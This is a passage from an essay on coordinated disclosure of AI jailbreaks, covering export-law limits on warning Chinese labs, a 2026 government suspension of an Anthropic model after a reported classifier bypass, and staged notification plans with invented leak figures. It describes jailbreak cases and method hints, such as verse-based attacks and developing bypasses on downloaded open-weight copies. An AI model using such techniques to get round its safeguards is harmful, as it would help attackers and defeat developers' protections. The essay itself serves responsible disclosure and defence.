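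The regulations don't apply to published information, so they don't stop Zhipu AI from reading about the jailbreak on publication day. They also exempt the results of basic research that the researcher intends, and is free, to publish. This may cover a university team that warns a lab a month before its paper comes out. A researcher who never plans to release the working prompt, which is often the responsible choice, has a weaker case for exempting the prompt. Someone who found the jailbreak in a bounty program has agreed to restrictions on publishing, which may remove the exemption.

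Perversely, the law is most permissive toward those who intend to publish everything. No court or agency appears to have ruled on a jailbreak. A researcher can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but the answer may not come until after the embargo ends.

American export law is much less of a problem for researchers outside the US whose work doesn't involve US technology. The Italian poetry team contacted DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen along with the American labs.

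### What happened to the Huawei exception

BIS has already had to decide whether companies on its Entity List may receive security warnings. It added the Chinese telecom company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the list in May 2019, then issued a temporary license for some dealings with them. Akin Gump's *Commerce Extends and Revises Temporary General License* quotes a clause in the license that permitted telling Huawei about security vulnerabilities in its own items. The disclosure had to relate to research critical to keeping "existing and currently fully operational networks and equipment" reliable.

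BIS asked for comments on the temporary license and received 25 before letting it expire on 13 August 2020. All 13 from companies and trade associations supported the license, and all 12 from individuals and anonymous writers opposed it. One commenter argued that security is only as strong as its weakest link, and that working with Huawei on fixes protected American consumers. Some commenters said that as many as a quarter of rural US carriers were using Huawei equipment at the time.

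The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) ended permissions to keep existing networks running and to support phones already sold. It kept the exception for vulnerability disclosure and made it permanent in a footnote to the Entity List, so that license requirements would not hinder such disclosure.

BIS evidently thought the Entity List might otherwise block warnings about flaws, or at least that companies would fear it did. The US government also decided that fixing flaws in a company's products served US security, even though it regarded the company as a threat. The same reasoning applies when a bank in Ohio runs its chatbot on a Chinese open-weight model.

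But the footnote covers only Huawei and its listed affiliates, and only networks and equipment already in operation, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to warn Zhipu AI. BIS could extend it to AI developers with minor wording changes. Until it does, a US researcher with a jailbreak that works on Zhipu AI's models should get legal advice before sending the details. Asking the lab for a security contact, without including any technical detail, carries much less risk.

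### Copying disputes and the US–China dialogue

Relations between American and Chinese AI companies changed in 2026, partly because of an American effort to stop Chinese competitors from copying models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information for this effort through the Frontier Model Forum.

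This makes American labs less likely to warn Chinese labs directly. They would share a jailbreak through the same channel they use to catch those companies copying. An American lab may also hesitate to give a suspected copier a prompt that gets the American lab's model to answer what it normally refuses.

Copying, though, gives the labs on both sides more reason to exchange warnings. If some Chinese open-weight models did learn from Claude or ChatGPT, and if Angell and colleagues' results on imitation hold for models that large, an attacker could develop a jailbreak on a downloaded copy of the Chinese model, where no company would see it, and then use it on the American model. But an independent researcher who has tested both models is better placed to warn both labs than either lab is to warn the other.

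In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the agreement, which are nearly identical apart from the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two sides planned their next exchange for November 2026 at the latest.

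The channel is unlikely to carry jailbreak warnings soon. Experts who spoke to VOA expect it to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, or an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A jailbreak that a researcher has found and kept quiet hasn't caused harm yet, so it wouldn't count as such an event. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

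If that happens, American labs will have a reporting duty of their own, and the rules in the two countries will differ less. A channel between governments would also give the jailbreak to the officials researchers worry about before any engineer saw it. The channel might be most useful to researchers for finding contacts. Triolo suggests that technical staff at AI safety institutes or new regulators could run it, and they might be able to tell a researcher whom to contact at a Chinese lab that doesn't answer.

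### Mistral and other developers outside the United States and China

Export law rarely stops researchers from warning French or Canadian developers. The 2022 cybersecurity rule targets a group of countries that includes China, and Mistral and Cohere are ordinary commercial recipients. The problem is getting an answer. There is no public record of Mistral replying to either CERT/CC's warning or the poetry team's.

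Two unanswered warnings aren't much evidence about Mistral, since OpenAI and Google didn't reply to them publicly either. The messages may not have reached anyone whose job was to deal with them. A researcher can try a named employee, or ask a national cybersecurity center to pass the message on, as Codenomicon did with Heartbleed through the Finnish center. Mistral sells its own service and publishes models that others host, so reaching it protects both its customers and people who use its models elsewhere.

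A researcher can't reliably tell from a developer's country whether a warning is legal. The 38 Huawei affiliates that BIS added to the Entity List in August 2020 include its cloud businesses in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Mexico, Brazil and Singapore. A researcher in the United States who finds that a jailbreak works on a model hosted in Paris has to check which company runs the server and, if it is Huawei, whether the footnote for vulnerability disclosure covers AI models.

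## Should governments be on the list?

In June 2026 American officials received a warning about a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model used around the world. They responded with the same export regulations that complicate a warning to Zhipu AI, and the model was offline little more than a day after Amazon's chief executive raised the problem. This is the clearest public case of what a government may do with a jailbreak report.

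### The 18 days of controls on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with the strictest classifiers it had ever used. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic rates as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Amazon researchers soon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

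At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A little after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department sent a letter barring all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

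On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but that figure is weak evidence of how well it blocks variants. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

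### Was it a serious jailbreak?

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and the government had offered only verbal evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. In a LinkedIn post quoted in The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, she argued that the technique wasn't a jailbreak.

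Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

The two sides were partly assessing different things. Anthropic looked at what the technique had got out of Fable 5. Officials seem to have looked at the capabilities the safeguards were blocking, since one told Axios that other companies' models didn't worry them because they fell short of Mythos. On that view even a narrow bypass is alarming, because someone might get further with the next one. Anthropic answers that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses, so recalling a model over one would stop nearly all releases.

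The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of the technique itself, though most of it comes from Anthropic or from someone Anthropic gave the report to. Anthropic also didn't mention the exploit code in its first statement, but did in its account on 30 June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the bypass probably hadn't exposed a general failure.

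### Who called whom, and why

Herrera and Nolan's sources describe Jassy's remark as almost accidental. Axios reports that Amazon called officials to share its findings and that at least five other companies also called. According to Nolan, a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. These three accounts could all be true. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss such conversations.

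The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. Anthropic's side says it had 90 minutes and no details of the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic, so the two sides may disagree about how much Anthropic knew during those hours.

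Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and sells access to Claude through its cloud, but it also trains competing models. The shutdown hurt it as an investor and host but could have helped it as a rival. There is no evidence that rivalry drove the call, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's top models. Still, officials who hear about a flaw from a competitor have good reason to test the claim before acting, but none of these accounts mentions a CAISI test of the bypass before the order.

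The case is weak evidence about how governments usually respond. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, though Sacks denied a connection. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems, had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A similar report about another company's model might have led only to a phone call.

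### Did the bypass work on other companies' models?

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

This isn't evidence that the jailbreak transfers across three companies. Anthropic noted in its first statement that other public models find the flaws without any bypass, so the jailbreak has no safeguard to defeat in those models. Testing for transfer would require a request that GPT-5.5 refuses when asked directly, then checking whether Amazon's technique gets an answer. Anthropic hasn't published such a test. Its results show that the technique gave attackers almost nothing new, but not whether it would work on a competitor's classifier.

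The technique may have little to bypass in other companies' models. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it says the technique unblocked only requests of that kind. A competitor that already allows those requests has no block there to bypass.

None of the accounts mentions anyone warning OpenAI or Moonshot AI about the technique. Some companies may have known, since the five that called officials are unnamed and OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum with Amazon and Anthropic. Anthropic also worked with Google and Microsoft on a severity scale afterward. But according to the public record, a government acted against one developer, and there is no sign that it checked whether others were exposed to the same attack.

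### What a government can do that a company can't

A government body can test several competitors' models and report results that no company can dismiss as a rival's advertising. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). A lab that runs such tests on another company's model may breach that company's usage policy.

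Officials can also warn developers who don't share information with one another. A government that receives a report directly from a researcher isn't bound by the Frontier Model Forum's limits on passing it to outsiders, though it may have its own constraints. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June, invites labs to give the government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before releasing them to other trusted partners. That access comes with nondisclosure requirements, which could limit what officials pass on about weaknesses they find.

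Only a government can force a product off the market. That can work quickly, but it's a poor remedy for a transferable jailbreak unless officials act against every affected service at once, and it doesn't reach open-weight models that people have already downloaded. In the Fable 5 case, an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 to get the same output. The legal basis is also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the export letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't written those powers with publicly accessible AI services in mind. The order of 2 June stated that its section on new models authorizes no mandatory licensing, but ten days later a person familiar with the matter described the export controls to Axios as de facto licensing.

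Finally, a government can keep the attack for itself. Anthropic's draft severity scale quotes a US government position that disclosing a new software vulnerability is in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases", which leaves room for exceptions. As with foreign governments, the safeguard is to warn developers too, so that they can block the prompt.

### Which bodies would receive the warning?

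CAISI is the obvious technical recipient in the United States, but its known role in the Fable 5 case was testing, not receiving reports. It is also part of the department that imposed the controls. CAISI wouldn't necessarily pass a report to the export office, but a researcher who wants only a technical opinion should first ask whether it would.

The UK AI Security Institute has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on fixes. It was also among the bodies that spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It cannot order a company to do anything, so a sudden ban is less likely, but the institute has to rely on the company's cooperation.

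The institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have also given advice on handling reports in a joint post, UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, which adapts software disclosure practice to what they call safeguard bypasses. Professional Security reports that the post builds on the NCSC's existing disclosure toolkit and the institute's experience judging a contest in attacking AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the post's main advice is for companies to define clearly what counts as a successful bypass, fix known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID.

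This is sensible advice for companies that run reporting programs. The two agencies warn that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a program doesn't by itself make a model safer. But they offer no procedure for attacks that transfer between models, and list how organizations could cooperate on them as a subject for further research.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission can ask developers of general-purpose models to fix a problem or withdraw a model, and can fine those that don't comply. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the office, but that duty probably doesn't cover a jailbreak that nobody has misused yet. Companies that build on a model can file complaints under the Act, and a scientific panel can send alerts, but the Act sets out no similar route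 for outside researchers.

The order of 2 June also created a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. The administration launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists the Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA as its managers. The White House (2026) says Gold Eagle has begun taking in vulnerabilities from across industries.

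A jailbreak doesn't fit that job well, since there is no patch to send to hospitals and banks. But a jailbroken model may find an unknown flaw in someone's software, and that does fit. A researcher could then send the software flaw to Gold Eagle and the jailbreak to the AI companies, but would first want to know who sees the report. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't settle who takes part, how long findings stay inside the program, or whether participants may tell anyone outside it.

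| Recipient | What it could do about a jailbreak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Test safeguards across companies | Belongs to the department that imposed the June controls |
| UK AI Security Institute and NCSC | Test, and work with developers on fixes | No power to require a fix |
| EU AI Office | Demand a fix or a withdrawal | No set route for outside researchers |
| Gold Eagle | Coordinate patches for software flaws that a jailbroken model finds | Designed for software, with unclear rules on sharing |

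### At the same time, later, or only above a threshold?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organization that would notify all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. This would keep a company from controlling what officials hear about its product and give officials time to protect likely targets.

Telling the company first lets it check the finding before anyone acts on it. Anthropic had known about Amazon's technique for two days at most when Jassy spoke to Bessent. It keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so with a little more time it could have searched them for other uses of the technique. It could also have compared Fable 5 with weaker models. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress also warned that the ban could make labs less open with the government. But a lab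 may play down a finding if it expects that officials won't hear about it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If researchers tell the lab the date on which they will inform the government, the lab has time to check the finding and a reason to act quickly.

The choice should also depend on severity. A government has few users of its own to protect, so the benefit comes mainly from helping others fix the problem. Suppose officials reach companies that ignored the researcher and so raise the average chance of a timely fix by 10 percentage points. With the earlier made-up values of 100 units of harm from the jailbreak and 60 from a leak, telling them prevents 10 units of expected harm, while a 2% leak risk adds 1.2. A 5% chance that officials unnecessarily ban a useful product,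 doing 20 units of harm, adds another 1 unit. Telling the government is still clearly worthwhile in this example.

For a jailbreak one hundredth as dangerous, the net benefit of telling governments is only 0.088 before counting a ban, while the expected harm from a ban is still 1. With these numbers, telling governments breaks even when the jailbreak would do about 11 units of harm. The earlier rule for companies had no such threshold, but governments need one because a needless ban does just as much harm when the jailbreak is less dangerous.

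A severity scale can help set the threshold, but the company whose model is affected shouldn't be the only one to apply it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would probably have got the lowest rating on Anthropic's draft scale, yet officials who knew of the same report wanted the model gone within 90 minutes. A researcher can also consider facts that don't depend on a rating, such as whether attackers already seem to be using the jailbreak and whether the developer has responded.

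If a jailbreak gets serious weapons or cyberattack help from several companies' models, it seems right to tell a government testing body on the same day as the companies. If the jailbreak is narrow, the researcher can tell the companies first, and the government later if the companies fail to act. The researcher should also say what each model does without the jailbreak. With that information, officials would have had Anthropic's main argument before deciding on 12 June.

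### When the company tells the government anyway

A researcher may not get to decide whether governments are told. As part of the agreement that followed the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant jailbreaks. It will also share the new safeguards so that officials can test them, and take part in the clearinghouse. It hasn't said how significant a jailbreak must be, and it made no similar promise to notify other affected labs.

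Anyone who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should therefore assume that the US government may learn of it, much as someone who reports one to a Chinese lab should assume that the industry ministry may. Unlike the Chinese requirement, Anthropic's commitment is voluntary and sets no two-day deadline. Before sending the details, a researcher outside the United States can ask Anthropic which agency it would tell and how much of the prompt it would share.

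## In what order, and in how much detail, should each party be told?

A researcher can give companies different details at different times. One company might get the working prompt immediately, and another might get a finished filter three weeks later. Fewer people then have the prompt, but the companies told later have less time to prepare.

### Four levels of detail

| Level | What the message contains | What the recipient can do with it | What a leak would reveal |
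|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-up | A jailbreak works on one of the company's models, and the publication date | Name a contact and keep engineers free | Almost nothing |
| Summary | The type of attack, the harms it unlocks and the models it works on | Judge the urgency, tighten existing filters for those harms | Where to start looking |
| Test cases | Examples that a filter should block | Train or install a filter and check it | Much of the method |
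| Full prompt | The working attack | Reproduce it, search stored conversations, build a filter, retrain the model | The attack itself |

The heads-up also shows the researcher, within days, which companies have someone reading their reports.

A summary can reveal enough for someone to try the attack. For example, anyone who hears that a jailbreak is written in verse can start writing poems. When the type of attack is that easy to act on, the summary should name only the harms and the affected models.

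Test cases are the hardest level of detail to share safely, because a test case contains the text of the jailbreak. Even if the researcher replaces the harmful request with a harmless one, an attacker can swap it back. A finished classifier reveals less, since someone would have to probe it to work out what it blocks. One party with the full prompt could build a classifier for all the others.

### What FIRST and CERT/CC advise

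Two bodies have written the main guidance on warning many companies about one software flaw. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, worked with a US Commerce Department agency on *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). CERT/CC has its own guide, based on decades of cases.

FIRST describes a middle way between secrecy and full publication. The finder or vendor announces which product has a flaw, how bad the worst case is and when the details will follow, but not the type of flaw. OpenSSL's developers did this on 28 April 2016, which gave users and other vendors five days to prepare before the fixes came out. According to FIRST, such announcements are common when a flaw affects so many vendors that secrecy is hard to keep.

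CERT/CC is much warier. Its *Disclosure Timing* advises "Don't tease", because a skilled person who knows that a feature of a product has a flaw can often find the flaw.

For jailbreaks, FIRST's advice suits the heads-up and CERT/CC's suits the summary. Announcing that a jailbreak works on a particular chatbot reveals little, since Davies's team has broken every model it tried and attackers can assume there is one to find. Naming the type of attack reveals more because it narrows their search.

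CERT/CC starts from the principle that "Not everyone needs to know the same thing at the same time." Vendors that write the fix usually hear about a problem early, because everyone else has to wait for the fix, while vendors that only pass it on can hear later. Service providers also sometimes hear early, if they can protect people before a fix exists.

Companies that join late may want more time. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case*, part of the Vultron protocol, recommends accepting the earliest end date anyone proposes and treating the other dates as possible revisions. If a researcher discovers a fifth host on day 30 and that host asks for two more months, the existing date stands while the other parties consider the request. This rule avoids much of what happened with KRACK, where the researcher moved the date as the list of parties grew.

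When information leaks early, CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* advises participants to ask what leaked, how it leaked and how they will respond. A partial leak is a reason to consider publishing sooner. Once the flaw itself is public, the embargo is over, and everyone should publish whatever advice they have.

FIRST suggests that a sharing group could expel a member that leaks. CERT/CC advises against punitive measures, though anyone may choose not to work with the leaker again. CERT/CC's approach seems safer for jailbreaks, because someone who found the attack independently can publish it early, as apparently happened with Dirty Frag.

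### Where the software advice fails

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a weakness in every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. CERT/CC's usual process didn't suit this flaw, because the inventors of gradient descent couldn't fix other people's products and CERT/CC had no easy way to tell which products used it. A transferable jailbreak is more manageable because a researcher can test models for it, but some of the standard advice still fits badly.

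Software vendors try to release their fixes together, since one vendor's patch can reveal the flaw in another's product. If one vendor is ready first, waiting leaves its customers exposed, but releasing early puts the slower vendor's customers at risk. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* gives no single right answer. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* offers three ways to handle a vendor that won't wait: shorten the embargo, tell that vendor later, or leave it out until publication, which is nearly always the worst choice.

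The problem is much smaller for a jailbreak, because a lab can update its own classifier without revealing the attack. Only the lab's announcement and any filter that an open-weight developer offers for download have to wait.

The advice to tell downstream companies later also needs changing. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes vertical supply chains, where one vendor fixes a shared component and the others build that fix into their products, from horizontal ones, where several products have the same flaw and each vendor must write its own fix. CERT/CC calls horizontal cases rare, but a transferable jailbreak is one, so every lab needs enough detail to build its own defense. The relationship between an open-weight developer and its hosts looks vertical, but a host can put a filter in front of the model without waiting for the developer. Hosts are therefore closer to the service providers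 that CERT/CC sometimes tells early.

The advice to publish when attackers are already using a flaw or a vendor stops replying suits jailbreaks least. Software users can often protect themselves by switching off the product, but the likely victim of a jailbreak is someone attacked with malware or a weapon, who may never have used the model and has nothing to switch off. If attackers already have the jailbreak, the researcher should send the details to every affected company that day, but the public notice can leave out the prompt. FIRST's suggestion to give working test code only to a limited audience, including the affected vendors, suits jailbreaks better.

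### Everyone at once, or in stages?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose simultaneous notice, which is easy to explain and hard to abuse because the finder can't give friends a head start. CERT/CC likewise aims to get as much information as possible to all affected vendors as soon as possible, although its advice on secrecy conflicts with that aim.

Telling companies on the same day doesn't make them equally ready to respond. A frontier lab may have a classifier team that can start that afternoon. A small provider without one could have the prompt for six weeks and do nothing with it. The small provider would be better off getting a finished classifier on day 21 than the prompt on day 2.

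Telling companies at different times can be fair if the order depends on what each one needs for its next step, and if companies in the same position hear on the same day. The researcher should write down the reasons for the order before sending anything, as with the size-neutral criteria for choosing recipients. Every recipient should also agree not to advertise its fix before publication day, so that companies warned early don't use the fix to attract customers.

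CERT/CC enforces such promises mainly by reminding vendors that they will need its warnings again. A vendor that keeps publishing early will probably not get the next one. This should work on frontier labs, but it is a weak threat against a small host that may only ever get one warning.

This example uses invented numbers to show how staging affects the chance of a leak. Suppose a jailbreak affects ten companies and the researcher publishes on day 45. A company that gets the full prompt on day 2 has a 2% chance of leaking it before publication, and the chance falls in proportion if the company has the prompt for less time. A company that gets only a finished classifier has a quarter of the chance over the same period. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98^E, where E is the number of companies, each weighted by how long it has the material and in how much detail. If four companies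 get the prompt on day 2 and six get the classifier on day 21, E is 4 + 6 × 0.25 × 24/43, or about 4.8.

| Plan | Chance of a leak by day 45 |
|---|---|
| All ten get the prompt on day 2 | 18% |
| Four get the prompt on day 2, six on day 21 | 14% |
| Four get the prompt and six a classifier, all on day 2 | 11% |
| Four get the prompt on day 2, six a classifier on day 21 | 9% |

Withholding the prompt from six companies lowers the risk of a leak more than sending it to them later. If leaks mostly happen when staff first read a message, sending the prompt later wouldn't lower the risk at all. But a classifier can't go out on day 2 anyway, because someone has to build it first.

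### An invented case from start to finish

A researcher finds a jailbreak that gets working attack code from the best models of three frontier labs. It also works on the model of one small API provider and on the models of two open-weight developers, one European and one Chinese. Four hosts run both open-weight models for customers. The researcher has tested all of these and plans to publish on day 45.

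On day 0, all ten companies get the same heads-up, which asks for a named contact. It contains no technical detail, so sending it to a wrong address or an unread inbox does little harm. A government testing body also gets one because the attack is severe and affects several companies. The rest of the schedule follows.

| Recipient | Date | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three frontier labs | Day 2 | Full prompt | They have the strongest models and most of the users, and they can search their records |
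| European open-weight developer | Day 2 | Full prompt | It can check the shared classifier on its own model and start on its next release |
| Government testing body | Day 2 | Summary | It can help reach silent companies without the prompt |
| Small API provider | Day 21 | Finished classifier | It has nobody to build one, and misuse may move there once the labs block the attack |
| Four hosts | Day 21 | Finished classifier | They can protect customers of both open-weight models |
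| Chinese open-weight developer | Day 21 | Finished classifier | The labs should have blocked the attack by then, so a report to its government would reveal less of use |
| The public | Day 45 | Summary, test results and the classifier | Companies that run their own copies can install it |

The researcher builds the classifier with the European developer between day 2 and day 21, using open models as Peng and colleagues did. This is slower than asking a frontier lab for its own, but a lab may not want to share its classifier with competitors.

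The Chinese developer hears on the same day as the hosts, 19 days after the European developer, because of the two-day reporting rule and because the attack still works on the strongest American models. If the attack worked only on weakly defended models, both developers should get the prompt on day 2. A researcher subject to American export law would also have to check whether the developer is on the Entity List before sending anything technical.

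The researcher can publish without including the prompt. For software flaws that Claude finds, Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. Companies running downloaded copies of the models need the same time to install a fix, which would put the prompt's release on day 90 at the earliest. With an attack this serious, the researcher may never need to release the prompt.

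### If the attack leaks on day 10

On day 10 only four companies have the prompt, and the classifier is half built. Someone posts on X about a jailbreak, and the researcher has to find out what the post contains.

If the post says only that several labs are fixing a jailbreak, the plan can continue. If it describes the type of attack, the researcher should bring the other dates forward and send the six waiting companies whatever classifier exists.

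If the post contains the prompt, the embargo is over. The researcher should send the prompt to all ten companies that day, because keeping it from them no longer protects anyone. The three labs can block the exact text and start searching their records. The hosts and the small provider can block it with simple text patterns, though the patterns work less well against altered versions. The researcher should also publish a notice naming the affected open-weight models. It should include advice for companies that run their own copies, but should not link to the post.

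CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes* rules out any new embargo once a flaw or an exploit is public, so the researcher can't ask the six newcomers to keep the posted prompt secret. The researcher could still treat any unpublished variants as a separate case. The leak may also ease the export problem, since American export rules don't cover published information.

In this situation the staged plan does worse than simultaneous notice, because six companies have no filter when they could have had eight days to build one. On the invented figures, there is about a 3.5% chance that one of the four companies leaks the prompt before day 21. Whether halving the overall risk justifies accepting that chance depends on how many of the six could have built a filter in time.

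The researcher can prepare for a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different wording of the prompt. FIRST recommends that vendors log who has access to vulnerability information so that they can trace a leak, and different wordings would help the researcher trace one across companies. If the posted text matches none of the copies, someone may have found the attack independently. If it matches one, the researcher would know which company to ask first, but not whether anyone there leaked it on purpose.

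### If one lab never answers

If one of the three frontier labs doesn't reply to the heads-up, the researcher shouldn't send the full prompt to a general inbox, where it may be nobody's job to keep it secret.

The usual waiting periods are too long for a 45-day embargo. CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive after repeated attempts to contact it, at least two weeks of silence, and either the end of the agreed embargo or, if no date was agreed, six weeks since its last reply. Waiting six weeks would leave the lab three days before publication. Anthropic aims to escalate its software findings to a coordinator after 30 days without a response, which would leave 15 days. A week of silence is a better limit.

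On day 7 the researcher can therefore ask CERT/CC, the government testing body or a named employee to reach the lab. Further attempts are worth making because CERT/CC's *How to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* attributes most silence to shifting priorities rather than intent. If a cloud company also sells access to the lab's model, the researcher can add that company to the hosts that get the classifier on day 21.

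The researcher should keep the publication date. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* gives the example of an embargo that lasts until a "reasonable quorum" of vendors has a fix, and two of the three labs, the hosts and the small provider would be a reasonable quorum. Waiting for everyone would let a silent company block publication indefinitely. The researcher should send the third lab a copy of the planned publication a few days beforehand, as CERT/CC recommends.

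The researcher should change what they publish, though. A lab that hasn't replied may still have fixed the problem, as SpaceXAI perhaps did after Barton-Cooper's report, so the researcher should test its model again just before publication. If the attack still works, the paper should leave out both the prompt and the type of attack, and give only the harms, the success rates and the dates of the unanswered messages. This puts some pressure on the lab without giving attackers the method. The Chinese developer would still get the classifier on day 21, but the researcher would have to be more careful about sending that developer anything else.

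### Who keeps the list

The researcher knows the attack best and can keep the list without help if it is short. CERT/CC points out that N parties form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the work grows quickly with more companies. The researcher, ten companies and the government body make 66 pairs. Sending everything through one person reduces this to 11 conversations, which is still a lot for a student finishing a thesis.

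A coordinator can take over those conversations and may already have contacts at the companies. CERT/CC runs its cases on a platform called VINCE. According to CERT/CC's *Communicating with Specific Parties in VINCE*, everyone in a case can see its discussion, including companies that join later. A prompt posted there on day 2 will be visible to the hosts that join on day 21. The researcher should instead send the full prompt to the coordinator in private messages, and the coordinator can pass it on separately. Even as coordinator, CERT/CC says it is almost guaranteed to miss a downstream vendor or to leave some vendors waiting for others.

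*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 reporting systems and presents a tool, built with feedback from 49 experts at 32 organizations, that helps reporters choose whom to tell. A reporter fills in at least six fields, and the tool preselects developers, coordinators and incident databases based on the answers. The reporter then decides who should receive the report.

At its launch in July 2026, FLARE-AI delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. For other organizations, it produced a file and a list of suggested recipients. One of its routes leads to VINCE. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists there review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

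The tool is designed to send one report to many recipients, so it suits simultaneous notice better than staged notice. A researcher who wants to stage the details could submit only a summary and send the prompt separately. Checking the preselected recipients also matters, because they can include the AI Incident Database, which exists to make such reports public.

### What to publish about the list

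The researcher should publish the list of recipients with the results, including the date and level of detail of each message and whether the company replied. CERT/CC's 2025 note gave the dates and the one statement it received. The researcher can also explain the order, so that a company told on day 21 can see why, and name the companies whose models nobody tested.

The companies' fix statuses should wait, because revealing on day 45 which services still have the weakness would show attackers where to use the prompt. The researcher could publish the statuses 45 days later, the same interval Anthropic uses for technical details, and tell the companies that date in the first message. If a service is still vulnerable by then, users deserve to know, but the prompt should stay private.

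The published record should also say how long the embargo was meant to last and whether it held. Nobody has real figures for how often jailbreak warnings leak, and records like these would let researchers replace the invented 2% with an estimate.
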